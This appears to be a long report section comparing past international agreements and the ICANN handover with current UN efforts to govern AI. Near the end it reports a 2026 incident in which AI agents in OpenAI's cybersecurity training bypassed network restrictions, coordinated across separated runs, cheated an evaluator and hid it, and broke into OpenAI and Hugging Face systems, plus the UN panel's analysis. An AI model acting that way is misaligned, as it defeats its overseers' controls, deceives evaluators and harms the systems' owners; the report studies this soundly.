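The parties used the clause in 1990 to turn the 50 per cent cut into a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. In practice they have decided by consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably made it harder to hold out. The clause cannot be used to add a new gas. That requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

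### Failures

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN for an international authority that would own or control all nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying existing bombs first and setting up controls afterwards. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949. The Baruch Plan asked a country that was behind to stop and open its territory to inspectors while the country that was ahead kept its weapons, and a Chinese government might see an American proposal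 to freeze AI development in the same way.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed after states signed it. President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969, and the convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972. It had no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders secretly expanded their programme soon after signing, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

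In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme also turned smallpox into a weapon, although the Soviet Union had supplied most of the vaccine that eradicated the disease. Cooperation on public health evidently did not carry over to weapons. Governments negotiated from 1995 to 2001 on adding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

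Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, have produced no rules. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Informal meetings began in 2014, and states set up a formal expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A review conference in 2021 ended without progress after Japan, the United States and others blocked moves towards binding rules, The Japan Times (2021) reported. In September 2026 the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide its legal status, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026).

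A further review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two more years to develop that instrument. Brazil's ambassador said that technology "is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The group may recommend making the instrument binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but states have not committed to a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

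Rivalry between blocs only partly explains the result. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian, lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, all American allies, preferred a non-binding text. In the same account, American delegates sought a compromise while Russia obstructed the talks from the first day. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as opponents of cluster munitions did in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China did not join the resulting treaty.

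### What scientists and companies did

Scientists gave rival governments a way to discuss technical problems before the governments were ready to bargain. At the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, researchers from both blocs met as individuals. In September 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested using sealed, automatic seismic stations as a partial substitute for inspectors, and Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The proposal didn't settle the dispute over inspections, so Pugwash had at most an indirect part in the 1963 test ban treaty. Many historians also credit the conferences with helping to persuade Soviet officials that missile defences would fuel the arms race, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting those defences.

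Experts sometimes made agreement harder. Soon after the 1958 Geneva conference, new American data suggested that the conference report had greatly understated the difficulty of telling tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that the data were wrong, but they complicated the talks. The physicist Edward Teller campaigned against a ban, arguing that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests. In Antarctica, scientific cooperation during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 gave diplomats a working model, yet a State Department official privately called science "the shield behind which these activities are carried out", in a document Beck quotes.

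Private groups have sometimes reached agreements that had eluded governments. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The two governments had argued about such monitoring for almost thirty years. The project still needed Soviet permission, which came only under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a test ban.

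Scientists and companies both influenced the outcome of the ozone talks. In 1985–86, an international assessment involving about 150 scientists gave negotiators a common set of estimates. The Montreal Protocol then required such reviews at least every four years, and its technical panels included industry engineers who could judge whether substitutes were ready.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed regulation for a decade. In 1986 it supported international limits, and in March 1988, after a further scientific review, it promised to stop production altogether. It expected regulation in the United States anyway, preferred rules that also bound foreign competitors, and hoped to sell the replacements. Those motives suggest that the threat of national law did as much as persuasion to change the company's position.

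In all these cases, governments made the final decisions. Scientists and companies had what Scholte calls an ancillary role, so the record supports consulting many actors more clearly than giving them a vote.

### Comparing the cases

The first six agreements in the table achieved at least their immediate purpose, and the last three cases failed. "Essential parties" are those whose absence would have made the arrangement pointless.

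| Case | Essential parties | Verifiability | Military value of what states gave up | Cost of restraint | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Two superpowers and every affected country | High: visible symptoms | None | Low, with large savings | 9 years to a funded campaign, 10 more to finish |
| Antarctic Treaty | 12 | High: open inspection | Low | Low | 19 months |
| Partial Test Ban | 3 | High: detectable from outside | Moderate | Moderate: tests moved underground | 8 years, with the final text in 10 days |
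| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Two superpowers and the states able to build a bomb | Moderate: inspections of non-nuclear states | Very high for those states | Low for the superpowers | 3 years |
| Montreal Protocol | A few large producers at first | Moderate: reported production and trade | Very low | Moderate, falling as substitutes appeared | 9 months, 13 years after the first warning |
| Accident notification | States with reactors | Moderate: radiation crosses borders | Very low | Very low | 5 months |
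| Baruch Plan | 2 | Low without intrusive inspection | Very high | Very high | 6 months to deadlock |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 2 at least | Very low | Disputed | Low for the United States | About 3 years to signature |
| Autonomous weapons | A handful of large arms producers | Low: software decides the degree of autonomy | High | High | More than 12 years so far |

Having few parties was not enough to secure agreement, since the Baruch Plan needed only two and still failed. The successes differ from the failures more clearly in how easily compliance could be verified and how much each side gave up by restraining itself. None of the six successes required either superpower to admit foreign inspectors to secret military sites at home. The superpowers did agree to such inspections in a December 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which allowed American and Soviet inspectors to visit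 each other's bases and factories. But that treaty came 41 years after the Baruch Plan, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

Governments reached agreement faster when more of the preparatory work was already done. The short negotiations of 1963, 1986 and 1987 all followed earlier proposals, guidelines or scientific assessments, and in two of them a recent scare had made leaders keener to agree. A government that wants an AI agreement within months of a disaster would therefore need to have the technical work done beforehand.

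### How far the cases resemble AI

Private companies develop frontier AI, whereas governments owned the bombs and most of the laboratories in the arms control cases. The ozone treaty is the closest match, but CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell substitutes to the same customers. Frontier models are almost the whole business of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and no substitute offers the same abilities without the same risks. *Brokerage in the Black Box* adds that governing AI is harder than protecting the ozone layer because AI is also opaque, intangible and develops quickly.

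The biological weapons case is more relevant to AI than the nuclear one because software is easy to copy. Distant instruments can detect a nuclear explosion but not the copying of a model file, just as outsiders can't tell whether a small laboratory is making vaccines or weapons. Training a model is easier to detect because it still takes large data centres that inspectors could find, as Barnett argued. A limit on training could therefore work somewhat like controls on nuclear material, but a ban on possessing a finished model would be hard to verify, like the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

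The Montreal Protocol offers a usable answer to the problem of rapid change. Suppose an AI treaty required safety tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Better algorithms would soon allow developers to build equally dangerous models below that threshold. With an adjustment clause like the protocol's, the parties could lower the threshold every few months without reopening the treaty, though a new kind of danger might still need an amendment. It is doubtful that the United States or China would let other states outvote it on a technology of military importance. The parties to the Montreal Protocol accepted that risk for refrigerants, which had almost no bearing on their security.

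Because AI has commercial and military value, states would also give up more by restraining it than parties gave up in any success in the table, except for the non-nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those states received something in return, and some also had the protection of a nuclear ally. An agreement on AI capabilities would probably need similar compensation. Incident reporting and safety research would require states to give up much less, and the precedents for them are better.

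### Did governments only ban what they did not want?

A list of famous treaties is a biased sample because people remember successes and easily forget proposals that officials abandoned before any conference. Six successes in nine cases therefore can't be used to estimate the odds for the next attempt. The count also depends on when the cases are judged. In 1962, when the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests, an observer would reasonably have counted the test ban talks as a failure.

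Sceptics add that the successful agreements banned things nobody much wanted to do. The Antarctic Treaty nearly fits this description. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs in the British Foreign Office, wrote that the parties "gained little from it" but would have lost a good deal without it. Nobody publicly opposed eradicating smallpox, and the American government had already decided that biological weapons were of little use to it when it agreed to ban them.

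The criticism fits other cases less well. The American military chiefs wanted to test nuclear weapons in every environment, but in 1963 the United States gave up atmospheric tests. Several states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have built a bomb and had reasons to want one. CFCs were useful and profitable. In each case governments gave up something valuable, but they had an alternative: underground tests, an ally's protection or a different chemical.

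Rival powers can also benefit from banning something that neither yet wants. Neither superpower planned to build missile bases in Antarctica, but each worried that the other might, and that worry alone could have led both to build them. This was an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants an AI system that escapes all control, so a joint ban on deliberately building one would mean giving up little today, but much more if either came to believe that the most dangerous designs were also the most powerful.

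## How did shared governance of the internet fare under rivalry and partisan attack?

A private body runs the internet's naming system, and companies, engineers, users and governments share power within that body. In the health, environmental and arms control agreements of the last century, by contrast, governments made the final decisions. Between 2012 and 2016 the naming system's shared governance faced a dispute between blocs of states and then an attack from within one of America's two main parties. It survived both, which makes it the closest precedent for governing AI through many actors.

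### What ICANN decides, and how

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates the names and numbers that let computers find one another. Its most sensitive task is managing the root zone file, which lists every top-level domain, such as .org or .fr, and the addresses of the computers that hold each domain's records. If ICANN removed a country's domain from that file, most of the world would soon be unable to reach websites under that domain.

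Until 2016, a change to the file took three steps. The organisation running a domain sent a request to ICANN, which checked it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, confirmed that ICANN had followed procedure. Verisign, an American company, then edited the file. NTIA's step was mostly clerical, but the agency also awarded the contract under which ICANN did this work, and could have given it to someone else.

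ICANN's policies start with the groups they affect. For generic domains such as .com, a working group open to anyone drafts a policy. The draft then goes to a council that has seats for the companies that run and sell domains, other businesses and non-commercial users. If a large enough majority of the council votes for the policy, ICANN's board can reject it only by a vote of more than two thirds.

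The board has 16 voting members. A nominating committee drawn from the various groups picks eight, three specialist organisations pick six, individual users pick one, and the chief executive holds the last seat. Governments have no vote and instead advise the board through a committee, which had 171 member countries in 2016. At the UN, by contrast, governments usually vote and other groups advise. If no government formally objects to a piece of advice, the board needs 60 per cent of its votes to reject it and must then look for a compromise.

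The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) brings together the same kinds of participants for discussion but has no power to decide anything. A UN summit in Tunis called for it in 2005, and it has met every year since 2006.

### Pressure from rival governments

In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia, China and several Arab states had proposed giving governments control over internet names and numbers. They withdrew the proposal, but the final treaty still touched on spam and network security, and came with a non-binding resolution on the internet. China, Russia and Brazil were among the 89 states that signed, while 55 did not, including the United States, Britain and Japan.

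ICANN carried on as before, although most of the governments entitled to sign the treaty had done so. The treaty gave them no control over the root zone, and the United States, which did have control, had refused to sign. American politicians were united on the issue at the time. That month the House of Representatives voted 397 to 0 for a resolution supporting the multi-stakeholder model.

American oversight became harder to defend in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, disclosed mass surveillance by the US government. The surveillance did not depend on the root zone, but in October the heads of ICANN and other technical bodies called for ICANN's functions to be globalised faster. Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, noted that the United States' special role had worried other governments and stakeholders for more than a decade.

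On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its role and asked ICANN to convene the groups that would design a replacement. The plan had to support the multi-stakeholder model, keep the naming system secure and stable, meet the needs of its users, and keep the internet open. NTIA ruled out any replacement led by governments. The United States had described its role as temporary since 1998, so Snowden's disclosures probably affected the timing of the decision more than the goal.

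### Replacing American oversight

Without the contract, nobody outside ICANN could discipline its board. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, warned on CircleID (2014) that "countervailing forces" would be needed to restrain the organisation. From December 2014 a working group drawn from ICANN's communities negotiated what those checks should be.

One draft would have made the community ICANN's sole legal member, with broad rights under Californian law. The board objected, and the negotiators settled for a narrower legal power to appoint and remove directors. Five groups now hold the new powers jointly: the organisations for generic domains, country domains and internet addresses, and the committees for individual users and governments.

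- They can reject ICANN's budget or dismiss the whole board if four of the five agree and no more than one objects.
- The board cannot change the most basic bylaws without their approval.
- Anyone harmed by a breach of the bylaws can take ICANN to an independent panel, whose rulings bind it.

The role of governments was the most delicate part of the bargain. Some governments wanted more influence, while many companies and civil society groups feared that governments would take over. Governments therefore became one of the five groups, but they cannot take part when the others challenge a board decision that followed government advice.

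These talks overran, so the agency extended the contract by a year beyond its September 2015 expiry. ICANN delivered the finished plan in March 2016, two years after the announcement, and the US government approved it on 9 June.

### The fight in Congress

Members of Congress divided over the plan within days of its announcement. ICANN (2014) collected reactions to it. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat, praised multi-stakeholder governance, while another reaction was that the contract should under no circumstances pass to a government. Congress then used spending bills to stop the agency from paying for the handover. In 2015 the House voted 378 to 25 for a bill that would have given Congress time to review the plan, but the Senate never passed it.

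In June 2016 the Republican senator Ted Cruz introduced the Protecting Internet Freedom Act, which would have kept the contract in force unless Congress voted to let it lapse. Cruz argued that the handover would help Russia, China and Iran censor the internet. The agency replied that blocking the handover would strengthen the case for control by the UN. In September Cruz tried to add the measure to a spending bill, with support from Donald Trump's presidential campaign, but Congress passed the bill without it.

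The attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued two days before the deadline. They argued, among other things, that the administration was giving away government property without Congress's consent. A judge in Texas rejected their request on Friday 30 September, and the contract expired at midnight, as Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector* reported.

The near-unanimous votes of 2012 had therefore not protected the plan once a Democratic president tried to carry it out. Its opponents could reply that they had voted against UN control in 2012 and now saw the handover as a step towards it. The model survived without winning them over because the contract would lapse unless somebody acted. To prevent that, Cruz needed a new law and a president willing to sign it.

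Reversing the handover has also proved difficult. In 2018, under President Trump, NTIA asked the public whether to undo it, but took no further step. ICANN faced a harder test in February 2022, when Ukraine asked it to withdraw Russia's domains after the invasion. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone.

The question is not settled for good. In March 2026, Michael Palage, a lawyer involved in ICANN for 25 years, discussed a new dispute in CircleID's *ICANN's Ultimate Demise*. A proposed reform would let a council remove operators of the internet's 13 root servers, which answer queries about the root zone. US agencies, two of them military, run three of the 13. Palage warned that adopting the reform might provoke an executive order to reclaim the old contract. Mueller answered that the servers are global infrastructure, and that calling them national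 assets encourages China, India and Russia to demand their own.

### A failed initiative and a narrow escape at the UN

A multi-stakeholder body can also fail because the people it claims to represent reject it. In April 2014 Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference prompted by the Snowden disclosures. The 1,480 participants, from 97 countries, agreed on non-binding principles. ICANN, Brazil's internet steering committee and the World Economic Forum then founded the NETmundial Initiative to put those principles into practice, and the American and Brazilian governments supported it.

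The three founders gave themselves permanent seats on the initiative's 25-member council. Critics compared this to the UN Security Council, and the Internet Society and the Internet Architecture Board, two of the main technical organisations, refused to join. The founders dropped the permanent seats but did not win back support, and the initiative closed in July 2016, a few months before the ICANN handover succeeded. The founders chose the structure before consulting others, whereas ICANN's communities spent well over a year designing their own checks. A new AI body could make the same mistake if a few companies and governments decided its membership in private.

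The wider model came close to losing its UN endorsement in December 2025, when the General Assembly reviewed the results of the Tunis summit after twenty years. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN board member, describes the talks in CircleID's *WSIS+20*. Governments barred everyone else from the final negotiations, even as silent observers. On 12 December they challenged 55 of the draft's 127 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the text. When the United States hinted that it would call for a vote, leading American technology organisations wrote to the State Department to defend the IGF and the multi-stakeholder approach. The Assembly's president put together a compromise overnight, and governments adopted it by consensus on 17 December.

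The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) keeps internet governance "global and multi-stakeholder in nature" and makes the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) a permanent UN forum. Russia and some developing countries had wanted a separate IGF track where governments could negotiate recommendations, but they got only a dialogue among governments in which all stakeholders take part. The Assembly postponed a decision on lasting funding for the forum.

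Kleinwächter thinks the text's low ambition was probably its strength, because the two ambassadors in charge kept disputes over cybercrime, censorship and internet shutdowns out of it. According to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), the American delegation still had serious reservations about international governance of the internet and rejected the text's references to the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Within weeks, a presidential memorandum published in the Federal Register (2026) listed the UN department that hosts the IGF among the bodies the United States would leave. A permanent mandate does not guarantee the forum money or American participation.

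### Did the model serve American interests?

Many governments have seen "multi-stakeholder" as a polite name for American control. The United States decided in 2014 which replacements it would accept, and excluded the one most of the Dubai signatories would have preferred. ICANN remains a Californian corporation, and an article on CircleID points out that no treaty secures any country's rights in the root zone. At the 2025 review, Iran complained that the IGF had become a substitute for the equal cooperation between governments that the Tunis summit had promised.

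Two disputes support the critics. In 2014 people with court judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea over terrorist attacks asked an American court to seize those countries' domains. The courts refused, but the decision was still up to American judges. In the other dispute, the company Amazon applied in 2012 to run the domain .amazon, and Brazil and Peru objected. ICANN's board rejected the application in 2014 on the advice of governments. An independent panel ruled in 2017 that the board had relied too heavily on that advice. Amazon had the money to keep fighting for seven years, and ICANN approved its application in 2019.

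Defenders reply that the realistic alternative was control by governments, including many that censor the internet. The US government also gave up a real power, and American nationalists attacked it for doing so. Stephen Miller, then an adviser to Trump's campaign, said in a statement quoted by Palage that the handover would cede control to countries such as China and Russia. ICANN's refusal to act against Russia in 2022 suggests that it does not simply follow Western policy. The critics are right about American law and corporate influence, but they have much less evidence that the US government has directed ICANN's daily decisions since 2016.

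### Why it held, and what AI shares with it

ICANN's task is narrow. It decides who runs a domain, not what websites may publish, so governments that disagree about censorship can still use the same list of domains. A few tasks in AI are similarly narrow, such as setting a common format for incident reports or keeping a shared register of security flaws. Limiting the capability of frontier models is a broader task, because it affects military strength and the developers' main business.

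Rival states also share an interest in one working network. A country could set up its own root, but if its names no longer matched everyone else's, its citizens would lose contact with part of the internet. Leaving therefore immediately hurts the country that leaves. In game theory, this is a coordination problem. The engineer David Conrad, commenting on Palage's article, wrote that every attempt at a competing root has failed so far.

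AI agreements mostly lack this protection. A state that abandons an agreement on frontier AI keeps its models and data centres, and may pull ahead. The harm from losing control of AI would come later and fall on both rivals, so it is not a penalty for leaving. Withholding chips or market access from outsiders would give states a weaker incentive to stay than the internet does.

The third advantage was that the institution already existed. By 2014 ICANN had run the naming system for more than 15 years, with trained staff and income from domain fees, so the negotiators only had to replace its supervisor. Even so, the handover took two and a half years. No AI body performs a service that every country depends on daily, so a coalition would have to build the institution and agree on its powers at the same time. The coalition could start with one of the narrow tasks, but success there would be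 weak evidence that the same body could limit what companies build.

American procedure also helped supporters of the handover, because opponents needed a new law to stop it and a divided Congress could not pass one. Supporters of binding AI rules usually face the same problem Cruz did, since they need a new law and their opponents only have to block it.

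## What can forums open to every state do when the United States opposes global governance?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is the first AI forum that has a mandate from the Assembly and is open to every UN member. The United States let the resolution pass but later opposed both bodies. Their first year therefore gives some evidence of what a forum open to every state can do when the leading AI power objects to it.

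### What the General Assembly created

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must declare conflicts of interest. The panel reviews existing research in an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can also write shorter briefs on particular topics. The resolution gives it no right to demand information from companies or governments.

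The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society take part, and the two ambassadors who chair it write a summary. The chairs of the second session, due in New York in May 2027, must also consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. Only governments negotiate, while other participants can contribute ideas, which Scholte calls an ancillary role. Neither body may deal with military AI, probably the area where the United States and China distrust each other most.

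The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, although the United States could have demanded a vote. The United States demanded one that same day on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

By February 2026 the United States had hardened its position, demanding a vote on the panel's members and calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to a Russian nominee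 with links to a state-owned bank. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

As with the ICANN handover, procedure helped the supporters. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States needed a majority to stop the panel. But the Assembly's recommendations do not bind states, so the majority could not make the American government or companies cooperate with the panel.

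### The first Dialogue

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Six months of consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that only governments ranked capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

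The distribution of computing power helps to explain the difference. In its first report, presented at the Dialogue, the scientific panel put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else. A government with no frontier developer to restrain has more to gain from access to AI than from limits on it. The submissions were voluntary, so the ranking is only a rough guide to opinion, but it suggests that safety proposals at the UN will need to offer something to governments whose first concern is access.

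Human rights also divided the participants. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law in their statements, while Japan, Türkiye and the main bloc of developing countries, the Group of 77 and China, did not mention human rights. Uruguay had spoken for that bloc at the UN in February, so its own position was evidently more definite than what the group could agree on. EJIL: Talk! found much more common ground on access to AI technology, and considered it the theme most likely to produce commitments.

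The chairs published an 18-page summary of the Dialogue on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the summary describes four areas of "emerging convergence", beginning with AI's promise for development and the gaps between countries in infrastructure, data and skills. The UN also launched an AI Resource Hub at the meeting (Richardson, 2026, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*). The Dialogue did not produce a negotiated text, a system for reporting incidents or a limit on any model. The resolution had asked the first session only for discussion and a summary.

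Opinions differed even by that modest standard. Six months earlier, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against "two days of scripted national statements". Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among experts on 23 July, at which several called the result a glass half full and some saw it as the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence AI governance. Others found the Geneva discussions too abstract.

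### The American and Chinese positions

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected international efforts to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. He repeated the message to the Council on 23 September 2026, this time using the word "superintelligence", the administration's new official name for all AI, including systems well below human ability. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he accepts international dialogue but rejects "a global regulator".

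Kratsios gives accountability as one reason for opposing global governance. He said that elected representatives would regulate AI for the American people, and that other governments should do the same for theirs. This is a serious objection to a UN regulator, which no electorate could remove, but a weak one to a panel of scientists who cannot give orders.

Competition with China explains the vote against the panel better. In February the American delegate said that such technologies would "determine economic and strategic competition". In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. A leading country that cares about its position relative to rivals has a reason to oppose any process that might slow it down, even one with no formal power.

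Kratsios also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", in the words of dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. This concern has some basis. Two days earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had noted that 22 states had called for exploring an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

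China supports a central role for the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in September 2026 that AI needed stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", an apparent reference to the United States. Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* reported that in May he had called on governments to advance both the panel and the Dialogue.

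China gives up little by offering this support at present. Neither UN body can inspect a Chinese laboratory, and the leading country would lose more than its follower by sharing technology. The position also appeals to developing countries, which have most of the votes in the Assembly. Meanwhile, China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025 and which twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish in Shanghai in July 2026. A UN proposal that required something specific of Chinese developers would better test Beijing's commitment.

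Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. But it has only 15 members, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution. The September 2026 meeting, which France convened as a briefing, was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

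Leaders of American AI companies asked the Council for more international cooperation than their government wanted. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed ways for states to verify commitments and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Companies may make such requests out of self-interest, because they want rules that also bind their competitors, as DuPont did in the ozone talks.

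### What both powers signed in New Delhi

The United States and China did endorse the same text in February 2026, after the AI summit in New Delhi. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, slightly more than the first press reports counted. The countries include Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine.

So many rivals could agree to the declaration because its wording commits them to little. The endorsers "take note" of a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of successful AI projects and a network of research institutions. In UN usage, that phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. On security, they "recognize the importance" of secure systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The firmest promises are to work towards "shared understanding" and to remain "committed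 to advancing our shared aspirations", and nobody could show that a government had broken them. The text does not mention frontier models or the loss of control over AI.

On Friday 20 February, Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration appeared late the next day with American support. Supporting the declaration is consistent with rejecting global governance, because the declaration creates no authority over anyone.

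A year earlier, the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement, apparently because of the words "inclusive and sustainable". The New Delhi text also covers shared benefits, wider access and energy efficiency, but it describes nearly every initiative as voluntary and mentions respect for national sovereignty. The American government may therefore accept broad language on these subjects when it creates no obligations. One case is not enough to confirm this, since relations with India may also have influenced the decision.

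### How the panel investigated an AI incident

The scientific panel had its first real test in the summer of 2026. Between May and July, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, bypassed the network restrictions in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. They communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that OpenAI disclosed the breach in July.

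The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, about two months after the disclosure. The panel found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that companies' current training methods can give agents goals that nobody assigned, and that such agents may break safety rules they understand and then hide the fact. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or make recommendations, but it describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with similar dangers.

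The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could examine a failure at an American company without political agreement because its findings need no approval from the UN, as its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's main summary line by line. The United States had voted against appointing the AI panel's members but could not stop them from examining the failure.

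The panel, however, depended on what others chose to reveal. It worked from disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the research organisation METR, and published studies. If the companies had kept the breach secret, the panel would have had little to examine and no power to ask for more. The same applies to any similar incident in a Chinese laboratory. Shared facts also did not bring the governments together. The day after the brief appeared, Trump used his speech to the Assembly to dismiss warnings about AI.

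In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the panel's account of what went wrong. They argue that OpenAI made the agents' behaviour likely by designing them with a fixed goal and weak restrictions. In their view, the brief shifts blame from the company to the model by attributing motives to software, and gives too little weight to legal liability. They also criticise the panel's lack of openness about how it works.

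The brief addresses part of this criticism. It explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind. It also attributes that behaviour to companies' choices about training and access, and discusses liability, though it stresses the difficulties. Still, Tucker and colleagues are right that choosing a case and deciding what to emphasise involve judgement, even when a report recommends nothing.

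The panel's co-chairs avoid recommendations because they think these would politicise its work, but it is hard to keep the panel's findings separate from policy advice. Two days after the brief appeared, co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements on safer designs. A government that already distrusts the panel may not distinguish its findings from Bengio's proposals.

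### Consensus, exclusion and endless discussion

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that including every state makes a forum legitimate but also makes agreement harder. The least willing state can weaken the "common understandings" if governments seek consensus on them in 2027. Governments could vote in the Assembly instead, as they did on the panel's members, but the United States could ignore the result. The parties to the Montreal Protocol avoided this problem only because they had agreed in advance that a majority could bind everyone.

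Critics also have reason to question who gets to take part. In July 2026 the head of the International Telecommunication Union, the president of Rwanda and the chief executive of the software company Salesforce launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues list no seats for civil society on the commission.

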